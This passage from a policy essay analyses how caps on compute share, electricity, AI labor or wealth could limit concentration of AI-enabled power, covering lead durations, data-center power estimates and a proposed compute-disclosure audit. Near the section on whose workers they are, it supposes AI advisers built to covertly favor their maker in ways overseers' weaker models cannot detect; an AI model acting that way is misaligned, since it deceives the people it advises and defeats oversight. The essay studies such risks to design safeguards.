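| Bounded, such as a test score | P(kC) − P(C) | shrinks to zero |
| Logarithmic: P = log C | log k | stays the same |
| Power law: P = Cᵝ, with β > 0 | (kᵝ − 1) × Cᵝ | grows without limit |

A share cap makes some mighty metrics meek. In an open race, the gap on log log C is permanent. Under the cap, it closes, and log C becomes the borderline case.

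Where the metric is bounded, the exact level of the cap matters little in the long run, because an actor capped at 10% eventually reaches the same level as one capped at 40%, only later. The gap along the way is smaller too. With the same constants as before, a lasting four-to-one advantage in effective compute never raises the success rate on tasks of a given length by more than about 14 percentage points.

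Where the metric grows with the logarithm of computing power, the cap sets the size of a permanent lead. Fogelson and colleagues suggest reliability as an example, counted in nines (99%, 99.9% and so on). Under the usual scaling law, a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve its error rate, so an actor with four times its rival's compute would make about a fifth fewer errors every year. Drafters should think in doublings, because lowering the cap from 40% to 20% reduces the lead over a rival with 5% of computing power exactly as much as lowering it from 20% to 10%.

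The hard case is a power law, which is roughly the relationship Whitfill and colleagues found between training compute and time horizon in two families of open models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The constants in the illustration imply that four times the effective compute gives a time horizon about twice as long. That may overstate the effect of compute, since the scaling law behind the reliability figure would make it only about a quarter longer. In either case, if one actor keeps the same multiple of a rival's compute, the ratio between their time horizons stays fixed while the difference grows. With a ratio of two, for example, one hour against two hours eventually becomes one year against two years. If an actor's leverage depends on the ratio, a constant cap is fine. If it depends on the difference, any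 constant cap above the rival's share eventually becomes too loose, and drafters would have to lower it towards equal shares.

Much leverage comes from contests, where an opponent's performance matters as much as one's own. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot handle prizes that go to whoever ranks highest. It does cover games in which a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and strength grows as compute raised to a power β. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so more compute gives no further advantage against a human. But if one chess program has k times the compute of another, it has kᵝ times the strength and wins with probability kᵝ ÷ (1 + kᵝ). That probability stays the same if both increase their compute in proportion. If β were one half, a program with four times the compute would win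 two games in three.

In contests between AI-equipped rivals, a cap on each actor's share of computing power could hold the odds roughly steady, which is about as close to a cap on leverage as a limit on chips can get. It would not protect people who have no AI of their own. Every capped actor would eventually surpass them, as computers surpassed the human chess champion.

### Getting there first

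The long run may also come too late. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, consider what happens in the meantime as training gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more and more actors can afford a model of a given quality. Under the performance effect, everyone, including those already ahead, gets a better model for the same money.

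Together these mean that large investors reach each new capability first, smaller companies later, and researchers and individuals last. By the time individuals have a capability, the large investors have moved on to another. When an improvement unlocks a qualitatively new capability, the leaders may have it to themselves for a while. Pilz and colleagues expect ceilings to erode a lead, much as Fogelson and colleagues do, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. But Pilz and colleagues think that even a marginal advantage could keep the leaders ahead in trading, litigation and other contests.

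If anything, their model favors smaller investors. It assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and everyone gets the same improvements, but the largest investors have increased their spending faster and may keep discoveries private.

A temporary monopoly may be enough to concentrate power. Pilz and colleagues mention companies that use an early lead to lock in customers or hinder competitors, and stay dominant after the technical advantage is gone. A government or faction that used a few months of superiority to seize an office or disarm an opponent would not need to stay ahead afterwards. The value of a compute cap therefore depends partly on how long the monopoly lasts.

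### How long does a lead last?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide rough evidence because many of their developers have far less compute than the leaders. Ho reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The measured lag of open-weight models behind the proprietary frontier is short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, and the gap on its general capabilities index was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on narrower tests, at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity (Lee and Barry 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight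 Models?* (Raschka 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These lags are shorter than expected from the difference in compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 11.4-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same algorithms should be about 11 months behind. Ho attributes the shorter lags largely to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Ideas also spread, but he points out that rich labs can copy poor ones just as easily.

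The short lags may be unreliable, though. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. Lags also change with the phase of research. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new technique and the others then learn to reproduce it.

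Followers can distill only from models they can use. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Chinese developers might fall up to nine months behind, because American rules cut off rented chips and American labs made distillation harder. An actor that wanted power more than customers could go further and release nothing. Six months is probably a reasonable estimate of the lead held by a company that sells access to its models, but too short for a government that keeps its models secret.

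A developer can lag only slightly behind the leaders in model quality and still operate at a much smaller scale. Pilz and colleagues expect that leaders could still run more copies of their models than anyone else even after quality had reached a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much economic value such an advantage has. For jobs that split up easily, ten times as many chips should do close to ten times the work, so the amount of compute is a better measure of leverage on those jobs than any comparison of models.

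### Too loose, too strict or about right

A compute cap is too loose if an actor can hide its best methods for longer than its rivals need to rediscover them. Suppose better methods multiply effective compute by three to six each year. Drafters who want to hold an actor to 20% of effective compute, and who expect secret leads of about six months, would then need to cap its share of chips at 9% to 13%. If the secret lead were a year, a 20% cap on chips would allow the actor 43% of effective compute at the threefold rate and 60% at the sixfold rate.

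A cap on computing power is too strict for an actor whose software is poor or whose work is already nearly as good as it can get. A hospital network that needs reliable diagnoses gains little power from its millionth chip, so stopping it from buying that chip protects nobody.

It also matters whether the limit is a share or a fixed amount. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would forbid training runs of more than about 10²⁴ operations outside one international facility, and they accept that regulators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two thirds annually to keep the best permitted model from improving. A share cap needs no such adjustment for progress that everyone enjoys, because that progress doesn't change rivals' relative positions.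 An absolute ceiling on one actor has two problems. As the world total grows, the actor falls further behind its uncapped rivals, yet its power over people without AI keeps increasing.

A share cap is about right when methods spread within a few months and the contest is between actors who all have AI. It also works well when an actor's strength depends on how many AI copies it can run. Of these conditions, a treaty might influence only the spread of methods. Aarne and Petrie suggest that security processors on chips could block a newly trained model from running until its developer had shared it with other specified actors, though they think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the copies.

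## Would electricity be a better quantity to cap than chips?

With a cap on electricity, regulators would not have to compare very different chip designs or leave out the weakest ones, as they would with a cap on chips. A megawatt is the same quantity whether it runs Nvidia's chips, Huawei's or a design not yet invented. Factories and robots need energy too, so an energy cap could reach physical kinds of power that a chip register leaves out. A large AI data center is also hard to hide, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat that the operator has to remove.

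Caps on electricity and chips would constrain different countries. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors. Each side would presumably prefer the cap that constrains the other.

### Estimating a data center's power from outside

Satellite images of an AI data center usually show cooling units, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI gets most of its information from the cooling units. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the unit's type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates:

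IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak power of the whole facility, including its cooling, is IT power multiplied by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies, or 1.4 for others. If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying that number by the server power needed per chip.

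Public records also help. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch modeled the capacity of seven cooling towers as 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Three ways of estimating the power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, agree to within about 11%. A stock-market filing by SpaceXAI's parent company describes clusters whose AI servers add up to at least 830 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) adds Epoch's usual 14% for other computing equipment to reach its estimate of 946 MW. The cooling equipment suggests about 850 MW, and the gas turbines about 900 MW.

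Few sites offer this much evidence. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW for a site like Colossus 2. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Sites under 100 MW are harder to find, and an actor under a cap would have a reason to build many of them.

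Grid records would miss some of the largest sites. SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposed campuses still plan to generate all their own power. Inspectors could count turbines, but the turbines' total capacity would overstate consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center's demand.

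Even so, outsiders can probably estimate a site's power better than its compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that Epoch revised its figures for Huawei's data center in Wuhu in November 2026. Epoch had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but it now lists a mix of four types, including many of Nvidia's weaker H20s. Its compute estimate fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch also gives different compute figures for Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents on one page and 1.5 million in *Trends in AI*. Power readings could therefore help to check a chip register. If a site draws far more power than its declared chips need, inspectors have a reason to go in and count the chips.

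### Equal megawatts, unequal compute

The main objection to capping megawatts is that some chips do much more with a megawatt than others:

compute = power × efficiency

Efficiency here means operations per joule, which is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Suppose two actors each run 1,000 MW of chips, and the first actor's chips are twice as efficient. A cap on electricity would treat the two actors the same, although the first has two thirds of their combined compute.

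Real gaps are at least as large as those in the table. The table uses November 2026 estimates from Epoch AI and its *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Data center | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
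| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle ranks first in power but third in compute. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much rated compute per megawatt as Horinger, so if SpaceXAI and Huawei each ran 1,000 MW at these rates, SpaceXAI would have 71% of their combined compute.

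China has been making up for weaker chips with more electricity. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system provided more total compute than Nvidia's comparable system but drew 559 kW to Nvidia's 145 kW, or about 2.3 times as much power per unit of compute. SemiAnalysis considers this a sensible design for a country that has added generating capacity equal to the entire American grid since 2011. A cap on megawatts would take that option away and leave the American advantage in chips untouched.

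The gap also distorts a share cap. If an actor holds 20% of the world's AI power and its chips are 2.5 times as efficient as everyone else's, it has 38% of the compute. If it also has the six-month lead in algorithms from the earlier example, with efficiency tripling each year, its share of effective compute is 52%. A 20% cap on power would then allow one actor more effective compute than everyone else combined.

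A fixed ceiling in megawatts would also allow more compute over time, because chips keep becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading chips has historically doubled every two years. Newer data fit that rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the compute record has doubled every seven, so compute per megawatt at the record sites has been doubling about every two years. At 40% a year, the same ceiling would allow nearly 30 times as much compute after ten years.

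Upgrades at a single site can go faster. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that between September 2026 and late 2028 the site's IT power will rise by two thirds and its compute 4.5-fold. If regulators froze the site's power at its 2026 level and Google still reached the projected efficiency, the site's compute would rise 2.7-fold.

Better software further weakens the link between energy use and output. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total use still rises, partly because people have moved on to agents and video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. A megawatt ceiling would force an actor to choose among these uses, but it would be a poor measure of how much work the actor got done.

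### Total energy, data-center power and AI power

A proposed energy cap could apply to an actor's total energy use, its data-center power, or only the power it uses to train and run AI systems. Total energy use includes steel mills, heating and cars, and data-center power includes non-AI services such as email, banking and streaming video.

A cap on total energy would mostly count things other than AI. The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts their current share of the world's electricity at about 1.5%. The IEA estimates that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%. Most energy use is not electricity, and by the IEA's figures data centers account for less than 0.5% of all energy used by final consumers.

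A cap on total electricity use would fall mainly on countries with heavy industry or large populations, and on companies that make things like steel and cement. It would barely affect AI developers. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, but that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed most of the growth in demand. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that total electricity demand grew by about 800 TWh, or 3%, which implies a world total of roughly 27,000 TWh. Data centers could double their consumption without raising that total if everyone else used about 2% less.

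The IEA expects a weak link between total energy use and the wealth and industry that AI creates. It estimates that an AI-driven boost to growth would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because the extra growth would come mostly in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries. An actor could therefore gain a great deal from AI while its energy use barely changed. The link would be stronger if AI's main effects came through robots and automated factories.

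Capping data-center power comes much closer to measuring AI but still counts a lot of other computing. Epoch estimates that AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, so running these for a year would take about 160 to 210 TWh, or 33% to 43% of what all data centers used in 2025. A government or bank with large conventional data centers could exceed such a cap without doing much AI.

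AI power is the right target, but drafters would need to define exactly what it includes. The Decoder (2026) reported Epoch's estimate that the world's AI chips, then about 15 million H100-equivalents, required just over 10 GW. The 30 GW figure is three times as large because it covers whole data centers, in which the AI chips use only about 40% of the power. If a cap applied to whole facilities, an operator that cut its peak overhead from 1.4 to 1.2 could fit in 17% more computing equipment. If it applied to AI chips alone, inspectors would need to meter equipment inside the building, losing much of the advantage of checking from outside. AI agents make AI power harder to define because they also keep ordinary processors, databases and storage busy, as Mytton (2026) describes in *AI data center energy in 2026*.

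Electricity meters don't solve the problem of owners and renters either. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and a meter at the gate would show only their combined consumption. Drafters would also again have to choose between capping a stock (megawatts of capacity) and a flow (megawatt-hours of use).

### How far chips can improve

Energy could become a better measure once chips stop getting more efficient. Physics sets a limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

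E ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips erase bits constantly, so the bound applies to all of them.

Present technology will probably stop improving well short of Landauer's bound. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current chips, can become. They assume that each transistor switch uses at least 10 to 350 times the energy of Landauer's bound, because a transistor needs more than the minimum to store a bit reliably. They allow 30 to 3,000 switches for each operation on 4-bit numbers, then add the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors.

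Ho and colleagues combine thousands of random draws from these ranges to get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The 16-bit operations common in AI take about 16 times as much energy, so the equivalent is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times what an H100 achieves. The uncertainty is a factor of about five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency kept rising by 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the low end of the range around 2033, the central estimate around 2038 and the high end around 2043.

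A ceiling on efficiency would help an energy cap in two ways. First, once chips reached the ceiling, better hardware would stop loosening an absolute limit in megawatts, and drafters could estimate in advance how loose the limit would get. Second, the gap between actors could close, because efficiency with a ceiling is a meek metric in the sense of Fogelson and colleagues. If everyone's chips ended up close to the ceiling, two actors with equal megawatts would have roughly equal compute.

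Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years at American industrial prices. If chips became very cheap, electricity would make up most of the cost of computing, and the actor with the most energy could run the most compute.

Electricity is still some way from being the main constraint on AI. Epoch's cost model puts the servers and networks in a gigawatt of IT equipment at about $26 billion. Five years of electricity for them would cost about $4.4 billion at the price Ho and colleagues use. Developers struggle to get grid connections, but the IEA also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which it expects to last through at least the end of 2027. Epoch argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than people think.

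The long-run case also depends on who can get the best chips. A limit on chip efficiency narrows the gap only if the actors who are behind can buy or make chips close to that limit, and export controls are meant to stop some of them. The limit itself applies only to current technology. Ho and colleagues exclude analog and optical designs, as well as reversible computing, which would recover most of the energy that chips now lose as heat. The first actor to get reversible chips working could do far more computing than its rivals with the same megawatts.

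Even if energy use matched compute perfectly, an electricity cap would not account for differences in algorithms. Timing may be the most important problem, because the central estimate is that chips will keep improving until the late 2030s. If a company or government does use AI to seize lasting control, it could well do so before then.

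## Could a cap count the AI workforce itself?

Hadshar worries about the work a small group can get done without persuading anyone else to do it. A cap on AI labor would limit that work directly, whereas a cap on chips or megawatts would limit the inputs to it. If one company's chips or algorithms got twice as much done as another's, the difference would show up in the count of AI labor.

Such differences are already large. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes the index Epoch AI uses to estimate how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. The index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word.) By this measure one Nvidia GB300 matches eight older H200s,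 though its advantage in rated speed is much smaller. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, made up about 50% of the world's rated compute and 73% of its capacity to run agents. An actor with 20% of rated compute, all in Blackwell chips, would therefore have about 29% of the agent capacity.

Even this index measures only what chips could do. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. A cap on labor would need to count the work AI systems actually do.

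### What is one AI worker?

The natural unit is the human workday:

AI labor in human workdays = copies × speed × hours × quality ÷ 8

Copies is the number of AI instances running at once. Speed is how fast each one thinks compared with a person, and hours is how long each one runs per day. Quality is output per hour compared with a person thinking at the same speed, so the formula doesn't count speed twice. Dividing by eight turns hours into workdays.

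AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. If they run all day and quality is 1, the company has the equivalent of 1,000,000 × 50 × 24 ÷ 8 = 150 million workers. But the forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. Epoch AI puts human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 6.3 a second. With Epoch's figure, the same copies would equal nearly 240 million workers.

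Inspectors could get the number of AI copies and the hours they run from a company's records. But speed and quality have to be measured against people, and the results vary by task. Even insiders give wide ranges. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting AI systems to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

As a shortcut, analysts often estimate the size of a company's AI workforce by dividing the tokens its models process each day by the tokens in a human workday. Suppose, for illustration, that the models process ten trillion tokens a day. The company has 100 million workers if a human workday takes 100,000 tokens, but 10 million if it takes a million. The same company could be far over a cap or comfortably under it, depending on how many tokens a human workday takes, which nobody can observe.

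Inspectors would also have to decide which tokens to count. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that in August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and human users 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text that they were reading again. Without the rereading, the agents' total is at most about 1.1 trillion, less than the human total. OpenRouter's traffic may not be typical, but any agent on a long job has to reread its earlier work.

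Money is no steadier as a unit. In Epoch's example, a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. An inspector using the engineer's pay would record between 5 and 100 times as much labor as one using the AI's price. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a cap on an actor's spending on AI labor would allow about 13 times as much work after one year.

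A share cap avoids part of the problem. If a workday of work takes the same number of tokens for every actor, that number cancels out, and nobody needs to know whether it is 100,000 or a million. It doesn't cancel if one company's model needs fewer tokens than another's for the same job, just as companies using equal megawatts can have unequal compute. A token cap would give every company a reason to make its models terse.

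### Counting digital workers

The best-known count of AI workers is in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which Epoch calls a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Using figures from around September 2025, it estimates how many human workers OpenAI's systems could match on tasks the systems could already do.

Epoch first estimates in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. OpenAI had perhaps 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, which implies about 20 trillion tokens if a message averages 4,000 tokens and other uses add a quarter. Combining the two estimates, Epoch gets a median of 19 trillion.

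The harder step is to divide by a human workday, and the answer depends mostly on how one defines it:

| Basis for a human workday | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people a known time | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain | none | about 100,000 |

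The second row uses tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. The third uses other researchers' approach, which Epoch includes only for comparison. Epoch's median estimate from the first two is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so a regulator could not use the estimate to enforce a limit. Still, the workforce was probably already large, given that the world's largest employer has 2.1 million people, according to Epoch.

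In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. A cap on the number of agents would count a small model and a large one as equal, so an actor near the limit would run fewer, bigger ones. Inspectors could reduce this problem with a standard workload. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. This gives a comparable count of copies, but it covers only coding and doesn't measure quality.

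Anthropic has disclosed a firmer figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This counts copies working for Anthropic itself, and leaves out the company's other platforms and customers' agents. If each agent did as much per hour as an engineer, 30,000 running around the clock would do 90,000 human workdays every day. At a tenth of an engineer's output, they would do 9,000.

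Anthropic also rated how much of the work its AI model, Claude, could do without close direction. It used a scale developed by Epoch that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did not reach AL5 on any of it.

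For a cap on power, these ratings may matter more than the headcount. An agent that needs a supervisor leaves its owner dependent on someone who can refuse. Anthropic's leaders still needed their staff, however many agents they ran. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck there. Only 100 people could refuse an order in a scenario the same article describes, where people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

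Accountants could perhaps measure this change without defining an AI worker. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, capital's share of spending on AI research, which rises as machines replace researchers and less of the budget goes to salaries. The share would also rise if a company bought more chips for training, so it is useful as a warning sign but would make a poor limit.

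### Whose workers are they?

Suppose an insurer uses Anthropic's Claude to process claims on Amazon's chips. Amazon can switch the machines off. Anthropic trained the model and decides what it will refuse to do. The insurer decides which claims Claude handles and what happens to the results. A cap that charged the work to all three companies would count it three times, so drafters have to specify which company the work belongs to.

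The leverage an actor gets from a workforce depends mostly on whether the actor directs it. A minister with a million loyal officials has much more power than a staffing agency with a million temporary workers, because the agency's workers follow the orders of clients who want different and often conflicting things. Similarly, an actor can direct the AI labor it keeps for itself toward a single goal, such as winning a lawsuit, breaking into a rival's network or designing a better model. When it sells the labor, the buyers choose the goals and the actor receives money, which a cap on wealth would count.

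Epoch's 7 million digital workers are therefore a poor measure of OpenAI's own power. Epoch based its estimate on the compute OpenAI used to run its models and on ChatGPT traffic, so most of those workers were following customers' instructions. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are far fewer, but almost all of them do the kind of labor that a cap should limit. The labor a company keeps for itself may also be better than the labor it sells because, as Hadshar points out, AI companies already use some models that they have not released.

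A seller can still gain control from the work it sells in at least four ways. First, a customer may be unable to replace the seller. If a ministry collects all its taxes with one company's agents, the company could change the ministry's policy by threatening to withdraw them. Second, the seller may build the agents to serve its own ends. Hadshar imagines a company, Apex, that supplies AI advisers to the council that oversees American AI. The advisers favor Apex in ways that weaker models cannot detect. Third, the seller may train its next model on the work. Fourth, it may use the same chips for itself when customers' contracts end.

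A reasonable rule would count toward a company's cap all the AI labor it keeps for its own use, and the labor it sells only when the buyer could not change suppliers within a few months. Auditors could test this by checking contracts and whether the buyer had ever run its systems on another model. The test would miss secret loyalties, because a buyer who doesn't know about them has no reason to switch.

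### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

Nobody has proposed a detailed way to audit kept labor, but one recent plan comes close. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow the development of more capable models by moving compute to other uses. Outsiders need someone to check what a company's chips are used for before they can believe it is doing this, so the paper calls for Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

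Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. It would sort the jobs into four categories: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company itself, and monitoring. For a research job, the log would also include the owner's name, the code and the data sets, with links to any agents the job started and to the agent that started it. For an inference job, the log would include the account that ordered it, the model used and the number of tokens. The company would also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids storing data.

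The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and use both AI and human judgment to divide the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the inference the company itself runs to support them. The company would also estimate how much of its compute stood idle, for example because new racks were not yet running.

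Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it reallocates its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
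| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the second row is separate from the third. The second row's 1% is the 20% that Dean and Larsen give for all capabilities work minus the 19% they give for research.

The company would publish such a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, drawn in proportion to their compute. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation, where a false statement would have serious consequences.

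Dean and Larsen accept that a company could still cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. A company could also meet the target without lying outright, by doing the forbidden work on outside compute or by choosing the most favorable label for research with two purposes. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown, but that figure is their own forecast for a system that does not yet exist. In their announcement of the plan on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, they say that they are not very confident in any given detail and published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

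Anthropic has already made a limited disclosure of this kind. It reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, a figure unrelated to the 6% error. Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter, since any benefit to capabilities is enough for compute to count as capability work. The two results are still close. In the invented company, other research takes 4% of all compute and research as a whole takes 68%, so other research is about 6% of research compute.

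### From compute use to kept labor

To adapt the scheme, drafters would mainly distinguish work for the company from work for customers. That distinction is easier to enforce than Dean and Larsen's, which requires scientific judgment about whether an experiment improves capabilities. Auditors already know how to check whether a customer is independent and paid for the work. They could also use the links between jobs to trace a chain of agents back to the person or account that started it.

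The published categories would need more detail, however. In the example, research takes 68% of the company's compute, but most of that may be training and experiments rather than AI labor, meaning deployed systems doing work. Inference for the company's own use is closer to AI labor, and the logs list it separately. But Dean and Larsen also count model tests and practice runs for training as part of it, along with the coding agents that a cap on labor would be meant to catch. Auditors would have to separate these uses, and also look for employees' agents running on customer accounts and for customers that the company secretly owns.

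A bigger difficulty is the 6% error, which may be tolerable for pacing but could be far too large for labor. A company that hid 6% of its compute would still have moved most of it away from capabilities. But AI 2027 forecasts a million copies working at 50 times human speed on only 6% of the leading company's compute, mostly specialized chips. If the error is a share of the company's total compute, those 150 million worker-equivalents could fit inside it. The forecast may be much too high, but the problem would remain, because a workforce of a given size needs fewer chips as models become more efficient.

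The logs also record chip-hours, which leave out speed and quality. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's own caution that compute is an imperfect measure of a lab's focus on safety, because some safety research takes a lot of time and little compute. The same is true of much work that could give an actor leverage, such as drafting a legal strategy or planning a persuasion campaign.

Regulators could therefore use the adapted scheme to enforce a limit, in chip-hours, on the compute a company uses to run AI for its own purposes. They could not use it to certify how many AI workers the company had. Dean and Larsen's reallocation would satisfy the limit without removing any chips. The company could quickly return the reallocated chips to its own use, so regulators would need to see the logs often.

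A cap on the AI workforce would suit states less well than companies. A company's kept labor is easy to separate from the labor it sells to customers, but an army or intelligence service has almost no customers and keeps nearly all its AI labor. It would have to open its logs to an auditor that its rivals trust, and the logs would reveal what its agents were doing. If it refused, inspectors could only use the size of its data centers to set an upper limit on its AI workforce.

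## Does wealth measure power once machines do most of the work?

A wealth cap would count the money an AI company earns by selling its systems' work, which a cap on AI labor would leave out. It would also count shares, land, factories and anything else the owner could later exchange for chips or workers. Some writers expect wealth to matter much more once machines do most of the work.

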